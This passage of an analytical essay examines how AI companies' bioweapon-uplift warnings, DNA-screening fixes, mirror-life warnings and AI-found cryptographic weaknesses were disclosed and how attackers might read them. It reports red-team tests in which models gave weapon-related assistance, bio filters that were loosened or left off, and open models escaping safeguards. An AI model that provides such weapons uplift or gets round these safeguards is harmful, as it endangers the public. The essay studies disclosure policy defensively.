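CB-1 is the relevant threshold for a small group, which would be much more likely to try a known weapon than to invent one. "Below CB-2" is therefore not general reassurance, though a reader could easily take it that way. Anthropic's wording on CB-1 is also cautious, saying that it "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. This is a decision about how to protect the model and does not mean that anyone has shown a novice could make a weapon with it.

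### How news reports changed the warnings

Most people, including most potential attackers, will have seen these claims in the news. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, covered the June letter for *Fortune* under a headline stating that AI is "making it too easy to design and create bioweapons". The signatories had written that lack of knowledge might stop being a barrier in the future, but the headline presented this as already happening and extended it to making the weapon. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* repeated the comparison with virologists but left out the admission that the evidence was mixed.

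News coverage changed OpenAI's 2025 warning less. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, reported a higher risk of "aiding bioweapons development", whereas OpenAI had described what its models would be able to do without safeguards. The company had promised not to release a High model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risk. Axios wrote that amateurs could in future "more readily graduate from simple garage weapons to sophisticated agents". OpenAI's wording was less vivid, but its definition of High is close to that.

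Zawahiri's memo is a reason to take the short versions of these warnings seriously. In it, he recalled his enemies' general message that the weapons were simple to make, but mentioned none of the qualifications that some of them must have attached.

### What the evidence shows about uplift

The boldest published claim of uplift came from outside the companies. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for RAND, describes conversations with three models from 2024. All three gave accurate guidance on a laboratory procedure for producing a virus, and the paper concludes that models can already guide "motivated users to develop biological weapons". Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. As a counterexample, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work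 to build a bomb.

The conversations are evidence of what the models could write, not of what a reader could do with it. The Norwegian case is more relevant because a man did carry out difficult work. But his work involved chemicals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about biological weapons depends on the unpredictable behaviour of living organisms. We also can't tell from a single success how many others tried and failed.

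Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and technology, made a similar objection in 2022 to the alarm over a drug company's AI model that had listed thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. She said the list did not mean that anyone could make the compounds, or that they would be stable and effective. Drug companies use the same method to find medicines, and very few of the candidates are usable.

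The best evidence on what novices can do is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one that could use the AI models of the time and one that had only the internet. Everyone then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
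|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The percentages in the first row represent four people with AI and five without, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

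This result is compatible with RAND's. The models may have given accurate instructions that beginners could not carry out, as people who think the work requires tacit knowledge would expect.

### Why a trial of 2025 models cannot settle the matter

The trial's models dated from around the same time as Claude Opus 4. By November 2026 Anthropic had tested Mythos 5.2 against the higher of its two thresholds. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which 32 people used the model for up to 16 hours on harmless scientific problems. Of these, 27 believed they could not have completed the task in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, which had come out only seven weeks earlier.

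If the graders were right, people using the model did three weeks' work in two days. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

This exercise does not replace the trial either, because it included expert teams and tested planning, while the trial tested whether beginners could do laboratory work. Models have become much better at answering questions since 2025, and people have had more practice using them, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Beginners might also still fail at the laboratory work, because a better explanation does not give them steadier hands or more time. Until somebody repeats the trial with current models, officials who cite the 2025 result as proof of safety are using old evidence, and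 so is anyone who cites RAND's conversations with 2024 models as proof of what attackers can do now.

The companies' pass-or-fail judgements are hard to compare over time because the standard has changed. In the spring of 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic revised its description of the threat from novel weapons. A model previously counted as dangerous if it could significantly help people who wanted to make such weapons, but now it has to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". Anthropic called this a clarification in its system card, but Mowshowitz considers it a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach.

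The change affects the meaning of the June judgement on Mythos 5. A model that can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" sounds much like one that would have met the earlier description. Anthropic may have had sound reasons for the new wording, since help that a well-staffed team could easily do without is less dangerous than help it can't get elsewhere. But someone who heard only that each model was "below CB-2" would not know that the meaning of the phrase had changed.

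Outside reviewers have also questioned the tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that Anthropic depends on exercises that need many people to run. It found that the company had added no automated test for CB-2 since the one in its May 2026 report on Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but was "not convinced" that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

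### Whether terrorists have taken up AI

Some terrorists use AI. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, for a study published in July 2026. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction.

This fits what other researchers expected. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian wrote that month that terrorists seldom pioneer new technology but are "often capable adopters" of it. In May, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin had pointed out that terrorists usually prefer technology that is accessible and reliable. Chatbots are accessible and reliable, at least for ordinary questions, but making a biological weapon is neither, even with a chatbot's advice.

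AI may also make familiar methods more attractive. In the earlier invented example, a familiar attack had a perceived chance of success of 0.5 and a value of 4. If AI raises that chance to 0.6, the value rises to 5, and the exotic method needs a perceived chance of 0.05 instead of 0.045 to be as attractive. AI could therefore increase the harm terrorists do while slightly reducing their reason to try biological weapons.

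No public case shows that an AI company's warning prompted anyone to seek a biological weapon, or even to ask a model about one. The case of the former Boko Haram members is evidence about AI use in general. As far as the published account shows, they learned from Islamic State's trainers, and nobody has suggested that they were responding to announcements by Anthropic or OpenAI. A private message like Zawahiri's may exist, but his became public only because someone looted it during the invasion of Afghanistan.

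The nearest thing to evidence about biological misuse is a report Anthropic published in September 2026. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). In one, a user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic blocked the request (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

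Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*. Ortutay's story nevertheless opens with efforts by "bad actors", and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) refers to "possible biological weapons development". Grant applicants describe their work to a funding agency, which would be an odd way to start a secret weapons project, although a government might use civilian research as cover. These users were also scientists, who presumably knew that viruses can be dangerous before any company warned about it.

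AI companies are better placed than William Cohen's critics were to investigate the effect of such warnings. Their filters record requests, so the companies could count how many people asked about biological weapons in the weeks before and after each announcement, and check whether any of them mentioned it. They would have to account for changes in the filters and for requests from journalists, curious members of the public and researchers testing the safeguards. Neither company appears to have published such a count. Even a good count would miss anyone who was encouraged by a warning but used a model that keeps no central records.

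### When the speaker also controls the tool

Cohen could do little to make anthrax harder to get after he had frightened people about it on television. An AI company can restrict the tool that it is warning about, and attackers may take the restrictions into account. The simple model can include this:

perceived chance of success = chance without AI + chance of getting the model's help × extra chance with that help

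Suppose an attacker thinks the exotic method has a 0.01 chance of success without AI and that a fully cooperative model would add 0.09. As before, success is worth 200, making the attempt subtracts 5, and the familiar method is worth 4.

| What the attacker expects | Perceived chance | Value of exotic method |
|---|---|---|
| The model will refuse | 0.01 | −3 |
| One chance in four of getting its help | 0.0325 | 1.5 |
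| One chance in two | 0.055 | 6 |
| Certain help | 0.10 | 15 |
| Certain help from a model half as useful | 0.055 | 6 |

The attacker switches to the exotic method only if they think the chance of getting help is above about 39 percent. A company can therefore make alarming statements about its model's abilities without encouraging this attacker, if the attacker also believes the safeguards work. Monitoring also makes the exotic method look riskier. If the attacker expects a 50 percent chance of getting help, the exotic method is worth only 2 more than the familiar one, so a modest fear that the company will call the police would be enough to make the attacker choose the familiar one.

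This gives companies a reason to publicise their safeguards along with their models' abilities, but news about safeguards is not always reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic changed its filters so that Claude Fable 5 blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests, because the filters had been stopping too much harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that requests in fields such as virology and toxicology were still blocked, but more people may have seen the word "loosens" in the headline than read about these exceptions.

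A week later, a second story covered a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the company closed the gap before disclosing it, the disclosure could not have helped an attacker exploit it. The story might still have persuaded some readers that other gaps exist, which would raise the figure in the first column of the table. But customers and governments needed to know that the earlier assurance had been too strong.

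The companies also deliberately give some users access with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which approved organisations can apply to use. Scientists working on vaccines need this kind of access. But the FBI concluded that a US Army vaccine researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and if it was right, the sender was the sort of person who would have qualified.

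The larger difficulty is that a company controls only its own models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can download open models and adapt them in private, outside any regulation. In the table, an open model half as useful as the best one is as useful to the attacker as a 50% chance of getting past the best one's safeguards. When Anthropic or OpenAI warns that AI can help with biological weapons, some readers will take this as a statement about AI in general and try whatever model they can get.

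Tests suggest that many other models would answer questions about weapons of mass destruction. In July 2026 the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reported that it had put such questions to 27 models. Fifteen gave information that went beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. Like RAND's conversations, these tests measured the models' answers, not what anyone could do with them. But if other models would answer, the safeguards of the two companies that have said the most about the risk look less like a complete defence.

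### The charge of hype

When an AI company warns that its product is dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful, so investors and customers may take the warning as an advertisement, unlike a defense secretary's warning about anthrax. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions the biology safeguards on the same page as prices and a list of the model's achievements in physics and engineering. Ortutay noted that when the company published its September report on misuse, it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Two days before the report, one of its researchers had announced that he was resigning because he thought AI companies were not developing the technology responsibly, so the company also had a reason to show that it was vigilant.

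The June letter is also awkward because the heads of the AI companies used a danger from AI to ask Congress for rules on companies that sell DNA. The request was reasonable, since leaders of several DNA sellers also signed, but it placed little burden on the AI companies.

Other evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. Safeguards annoy paying customers, as Anthropic found with its biology filters, and OpenAI has committed to delaying models it can't make safe enough. A company that only wanted to look impressive could boast about its models' mathematics instead of warning about weapons, which invites lawsuits and regulation. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book critical of exaggerated claims about AI, also signed the letter. His signature is weaker evidence than it looks, because according to the letter, support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of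 AI".

In September 2026, Peter Bergen addressed the charge that such warnings were hype. He recalled that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction had helped lead the United States into Iraq, and that terrorists had since managed to do little with such weapons. Islamic State controlled more people than live in New York City but produced only crude chemical weapons. Yet he thought the danger from AI felt like "a dystopian reality rather than politicized hype", because this time the heads of AI companies were raising the alarm, not politicians.

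The fact that industry leaders are giving these warnings is a poor reason for concern, though the concern may still be justified. They know more about AI than politicians do, but they have their own motives for exaggerating and no special knowledge of terrorists or of what goes wrong in a secret laboratory. Bergen also quoted the comparison with virologists without the sentence about mixed evidence that follows it. The tests are a better basis for concern because outsiders can examine and repeat them. So far they show that models are improving quickly at the intellectual part of the work, but they provide no clear evidence that a novice can complete the practical part.

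If the companies are exaggerating, their warnings might expose terrorists as well as divert them to a method that will probably fail. A terrorist who believes the warnings and asks a commercial chatbot for help is typing the plan into a system that its owner monitors. But this works only while the best-known models are monitored, and a terrorist careful enough to be dangerous is likely to choose an open model.

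Silence would also have drawbacks. Gounder pointed out that Anthropic had blocked the five chats voluntarily, and that no law provided guardrails. Governments can hardly decide whether to require such safeguards if the companies that understand the models keep their concerns private. Other developers, who might release a similar model without filters, also need the warning. Filters are hard to keep secret anyway, because biologists will notice when their harmless questions are blocked.

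AI companies already withhold some details. In a 2025 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding "sensitive details that could help bad actors get around our safeguards". This protects the safeguards, but the announcement's main conclusion, that models would soon be able to help a novice make biological weapons, was the part most likely to attract an attacker.

### What the law makes companies publish

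State laws are beginning to require AI companies to discuss these risks publicly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. They must also publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will likewise require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks.

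California's law lets developers redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. New York's law allows similar redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the scope of the company's redactions.

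These rules are well suited to hiding instructions, test questions and weaknesses in safeguards. They do less to reduce an attention hazard, because the law requires a company to publish its overall assessment of the risk, which is what newspapers report. Redaction for trade secrets also creates a problem similar to one in Shapiro and Siegel's survey of officials. A company can use secrecy to avoid blame or to protect the public, and readers cannot easily tell which it is doing.

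Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so officials can learn of a dangerous failure without revealing it to the public, including other attackers. Blocked requests like the five Anthropic described would apparently not count as incidents, because no harm followed. The company can still choose whether to announce such attempts.

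California's law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. As worded, this covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. A company that warned of uplift after its own tests had found none might be breaking the law, but the law might also let it redact the test results that would prove the violation.

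## Warning defenders first: mirror life, DNA screening and cryptography

Redaction controls what a warning contains, but who hears it first also matters. Staged disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a weakness, and telling the public later or in less detail. Security researchers often do this when they find a flaw in someone else's software.

Three recent disclosures followed very different schedules. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned everyone at once about mirror life, which did not yet exist. Microsoft researchers and their partners worked for almost two years on a weakness in the software that checks DNA orders before describing it in *Science*. In December 2026 American officials urged organisations to replace their encryption without saying what was wrong with it.

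### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth generally uses only one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues warned about such organisms in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), which also appeared in *Science*. The group included two Nobel laureates and people who had spent years working towards the technology. Some of its members later wrote in Think Global Health that scientists could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years, and that it might resist many human immune defences.

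*Policy Forum* (2024), a press release about the article, says the authors were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could be so dangerous, and asked other scientists to check their reasoning. They thought nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they were safe, and that this restriction would hinder useful research very little.

No fix could be prepared in private, but scientists and funders could still decide not to build the organism, and that decision is easier before laboratories have committed careers and money to the work. Private letters to the laboratories already in the field would have missed everyone who joined it over the next 10 to 30 years. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary published that month, called the threat avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". Funders who turn down a project want to know that others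 will too, and a public warning can give them that assurance.

The authors also released a detailed technical report on how feasible mirror bacteria are and what harm they could do. Biologists could hardly test the argument without seeing it, but publishing the report created an attention hazard, because anyone could read its claims about the feasibility of something potentially catastrophic.

Public statements about how hard mirror life is to make should limit that hazard for now. James Smith, a co-author of the warning, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate it would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion to make mirror life, starting from present knowledge. The lower figure is at least 125,000 times the reported budget of al-Qaeda's biological project. No small group could pay that much, though a government could.

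Smith also said that a mirror bacterium would only have to grow to do harm. If that is right, mirror life would resemble a nuclear bomb more than the biological weapons Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied, because most of the difficulty would come at the start. Controls on the early research could then provide much of the protection that guarding plutonium does. But the two remarks affect an attacker in opposite ways, because one makes an attack look harder and the other makes it look more effective. Making a mirror bacterium will also probably get easier as ordinary research advances, so the discouraging remark will become outdated sooner than the frightening one.

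A government would have little use for an organism that could spread back to its own people, as Curran and Eyal argued about pandemic weapons generally. An apocalyptic group might not mind that danger. Those who published the warning in effect accepted a small risk of interesting such a group many years early in exchange for a good chance of influencing the scientists the group would depend on.

The response has included a series of meetings, and when the warning came out, the planned hosts included universities in Manchester and Singapore. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) comments on a workshop about biosafety and biosecurity. Workshops can build agreement among scientists but cannot bind a laboratory that disagrees. Smith said in 2025 that a newcomer could probably become their country's expert on mirror life policy within weeks or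 months, which implies that few officials had been working on it. Mirror life is at least a decade away, so slow progress does less harm than it would for a weakness that somebody could exploit now.

### The repair of DNA screening

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening software checks the orders for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, call this step a "choke point", because a protein designed on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it.

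According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the problem came to light two years earlier, when Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety in October 2023. With his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker, he tested the screening at four DNA companies with sequences designed by AI. Nearly all of the potentially harmful ones passed. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council held up the paper and told Horvitz that he probably did not want to distribute it.

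The official gave that advice early enough to matter, before the details had spread. In the milk dispute, the health department asked for a delay only after Wein had described his findings in a newspaper. In the DNA case, the researchers could also take the problem to the fairly small number of companies that sell synthetic DNA or write the software that checks it, and those companies could change the software without asking their customers to do anything.

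*The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, dates the first technical report to 27 October 2023. The paper in *Science* came out about 23 months later, on 2 October 2025. In between, Microsoft worked with the software's makers and with DNA suppliers. One supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, described its part in developing the new methods. An earlier report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, had already explained the joint effort, so the work was not kept completely quiet before the *Science* paper.

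Donlon, writing for an engineering trade site, reported that the repaired tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Virtually every sequence had got past the tools in the earlier test, so this is a large improvement, although the two sets of sequences may not be strictly comparable. The 97 percent figure measures the software's performance on a list of sequences, which is different from the chance of stopping an attacker. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked.

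The researchers published their main findings but placed the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation that asks applicants who they are and why they need the data. The data are in tiers, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous parts. Approved researchers can check the results or test new software, while everyone else learns only that a weakness existed and that the companies have mostly repaired it. The system depends on the reviewers' judgement, and it cannot recall data that an approved user passes on.

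The paper might have persuaded some readers that screening is easy to beat. But it also reported the repair, which those readers had equal reason to believe. The repair still leaves gaps that no patch can close. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that the software looks for known proteins of concern, and that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has seen before remains a significant challenge. Better software also doesn't help when a supplier does no screening, which is one reason the signatories of the June 2026 letter on AI and biological weapons wanted Congress to make screening compulsory.

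### Anthropic's lattice papers

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could solve some of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore adopted "post-quantum" standards based on other problems. Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are grids in many dimensions that are very hard to navigate without a secret key.

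Anthropic had already tried staged disclosure in cryptography that summer, when one of its researchers used an AI model to find a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the company told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and then coordinated the public announcement with them. The designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition in July, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). One small team could make the whole repair, and few people can have been relying on HAWK because it was still a candidate.

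The next disclosure concerned standards that organisations had begun to use. Anthropic sent its results to several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day, so anyone who read the alarming result could also read an independent opinion of it.

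The alarming result was a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the kind that the two standards use. Its importance lies in how the work grows with the size of the problem. For a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 doubles the exponent. The new algorithm's running time grows more like

n^(log n) = 2^((log n)²)

with logarithms to base 2. Here the same doubling raises the exponent only from 64 to 81. In principle, enlarging these lattices would add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

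But these formulas leave out the other factors in the running time, which are enormous in practice. The panel called the scale of the attack "galactic". Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach. Anthropic found no faster attack by ordinary computers, and its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

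CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the switch to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level that each use allows, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. It also wanted AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break each one. Such records of serious, failed attempts would help defenders choose a system and give attackers a reason to expect failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants histories of failed weapons programmes to serve the same purpose in biology.

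On 3 December, after assessing the research that Anthropic reported, NIST said it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards" (NIST, 2026). It also told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards.

The careful schedule did not prevent a scare. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, says AI and security researchers had speculated for days about a "bombshell" in encryption before the papers appeared. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Both statements were true, but an organisation looking for an excuse to put off an expensive upgrade could quote the second. That probably made the panel's advice not to delay especially useful.

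### The discoveries that remain secret

Two days later, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies did not mean Anthropic's papers, although this was unclear at first, as Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds*. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

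Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the outline in a joint statement on 5 December. They wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings, and that they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

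The post-quantum standards fix the weakness by using different mathematics, but they have to be adopted across an enormous number of websites, devices and private networks, some of which need new hardware. An executive order from June 2026 gives American agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. No government could brief every owner in secret, so officials had to warn them publicly while most of the weak systems were still running.

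### How the warning conveyed urgency without a method

The joint statement said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Read literally, this denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread, so it could still be immediate for a few targets or affect many people later. Whitehouse went further and said there was "no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and he told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

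The NSA conveyed the urgency through its instructions instead, telling operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A weakness can therefore be urgent before anyone can exploit it, because switching later does not protect messages that have already been recorded. The agency could give this reason without revealing anything about the new discoveries, since it already applied to the threat from quantum computers.

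Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice on the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were bringing forward the change to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. A warning is more convincing when people who know what the weakness is pay for a faster repair themselves than when they only recommend one. The companies may have had other reasons to hurry, since foreign spies have an obvious interest in AI laboratories. Their timetable is therefore an imperfect guide to how soon anyone else is at risk. The NCSC also called for "urgent action", but it kept its existing target of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

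The warning inevitably told mathematicians everywhere that a weakness exists and that an AI model helped to find it, which encourages them to look. In Shapiro and Siegel's race to find weaknesses, this news speeds up the attackers' search even though it contains no data. But it gave terrorist groups nothing they could use, and the people it might encourage are mostly experts working for foreign governments, many of whom were presumably searching already.

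Advice also points to the weakness it is meant to fix. The NSA's guidance listed several methods for operators to remove, without saying that anybody had broken them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how a respected software maintainer used the list to guess which widely used method the discovery affected. A well-known security writer then reported hearing much the same from a source. Both may be wrong, but outsiders took only a day or two to reach a specific and plausible guess despite the official silence. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, gave less away when he advised people to assume that all the main older methods were affected. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he confirmed that Cloudflare had been briefed and said, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Advising people to replace all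 the older methods conceals which are weak, but it also makes more work for them.

### The objections to official silence

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thinks the silence did harm. He argues that without solid information, people panic and may rush a change that needs years of planning and testing, and that a hurried upgrade can take down important systems. NIST, which civilian organisations look to for guidance, named no algorithms. Its statement of confidence seemed to refer only to the published lattice papers, which did not explain the secret discoveries.

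The first days support part of this complaint. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that they had found real weaknesses. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. But it is too early to say whether anyone has broken a system by hurrying. Much of the confusion also came from publishing two unrelated pieces of cryptographic news within three days. The government and Anthropic could perhaps have avoided this without revealing any secret.

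Soghoian's other objection is that staged disclosure assumes the first people told want to fix the weakness. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness open. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew about these weaknesses before the companies did, and thinks the government's process for weighing secrecy against safety favours secrecy. Nobody without access to classified information can answer him. In this case the agency did urge people to stop using the weak methods, as a defender would. It would be more worrying if a company had reported a weakness and no advice had followed.

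The first stage may also become permanent. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the agency was also considering tighter restrictions. According to Soghoian, who cites Reuters, the proposed rules include security clearances and a "first look" at any findings. Anthropic and OpenAI had argued in their statement that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that American laboratories are not the only ones looking. If other countries' researchers are close behind, stopping the search would mainly slow the defenders. A pause of a few months might still be sensible while organisations repair the weaknesses already found.

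### Why the number of defenders matters

Counting HAWK, the lattice papers and the secret discoveries separately gives five disclosures to compare.

| Disclosure | Who heard first | Head start before publication | Detail made public | What defenders could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life | Everyone | None, but the danger was at least ten years away | Nearly all | Refuse to fund or build it |
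| DNA screening | A White House official, software makers and DNA suppliers | About 23 months | The findings, but not the sensitive data | Update the software |
| HAWK | Its designers | About a month | The attack | Withdraw the scheme |
| Lattice papers | The government and outside cryptographers | Two weeks for the cryptographers | The full papers | Keep switching, and choose stronger settings |
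| Secret discoveries | Governments and some companies | Not yet over | Almost none | Replace old encryption |

Warning defenders first is useful only if they can act before everyone else finds out, as they could with HAWK and DNA screening. If no fix exists, a private warning worries defenders without making them safer. They may start working on a fix, but then only the people who could invent one need to be warned.

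A secret also becomes harder to keep with each person who hears it. If each organisation told has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance that none of 10 organisations leaks is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. With 500 organisations it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. The real figures are unknown and probably vary a great deal, but a repair that 500 organisations have to make will probably become public before the last of them has finished. The slowest will then face attackers who know what to look for.

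Fortunately, the number of parties that need briefing can be reduced. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get the protection without doing anything. A few companies make the browsers and run the networks that carry much of that traffic, so briefing them covers a large share of the problem. The owners of old equipment and specialised private systems are harder to reach. Following CIRG's advice to design systems whose encryption is easy to replace would make each owner's repair quicker after the next discovery.

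Choke points have the same effect outside computing. A health service cannot prepare every hospital for every engineered protein, but a fairly small number of suppliers can refuse to make the DNA. The people who control a scarce ingredient or service are often the best ones to tell first, even if they did not cause the weakness and will not be the victims.

Sometimes there is no repair and no small group that could make one. William Cohen's anthrax warning with a bag of sugar came close to this situation, since hardly any viewers could do anything about anthrax. Staged disclosure then has no meaningful first stage. A discoverer can still ask a few experts to check the finding, encourage research into a repair without advertising the weakness, and withhold the details in the meantime. If the danger is years away, people can also agree not to create it, as the scientists who warned about mirror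 life hope. If the danger already exists, officials may need public support to pay for a repair, and they will have to ask for that support where attackers can hear them.

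## How to word a public warning about a possible attack

The most practical advice on public communication that attackers may see comes from Britain, where government advisers teach venues and schools to write with a hostile reader in mind. Biologists, journal editors and AI companies have written their own rules for different purposes. Together, these rules cover most of what someone drafting a warning needs.

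### What British venues say about their security

Attackers usually study a target first, often online. The British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) saw this as an opportunity, because somebody who searches a venue's website for weaknesses will also read what it says about its guards. *Hostile Reconnaissance* (CPNI, 2016) recommends the "intelligent, co-ordinated promotion" of security measures, so that a hostile person expects the reconnaissance or the attack to fail. The *Security-Minded Communications guidance* from CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), goes further and aims to convince attackers that they "will almost certainly fail".

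NaCTSO's *Communication* (2020), advice from counterterrorism police, reduced the method to three steps. A venue audits what it has already published, removes or counters anything useful to an attacker, and then publicises its security without giving details. For example, it might thank the camera operator who spotted a visitor in need of medical help. Visitors read this as a story about good service, but it also shows an attacker that somebody is watching the screens, without revealing where the cameras are.

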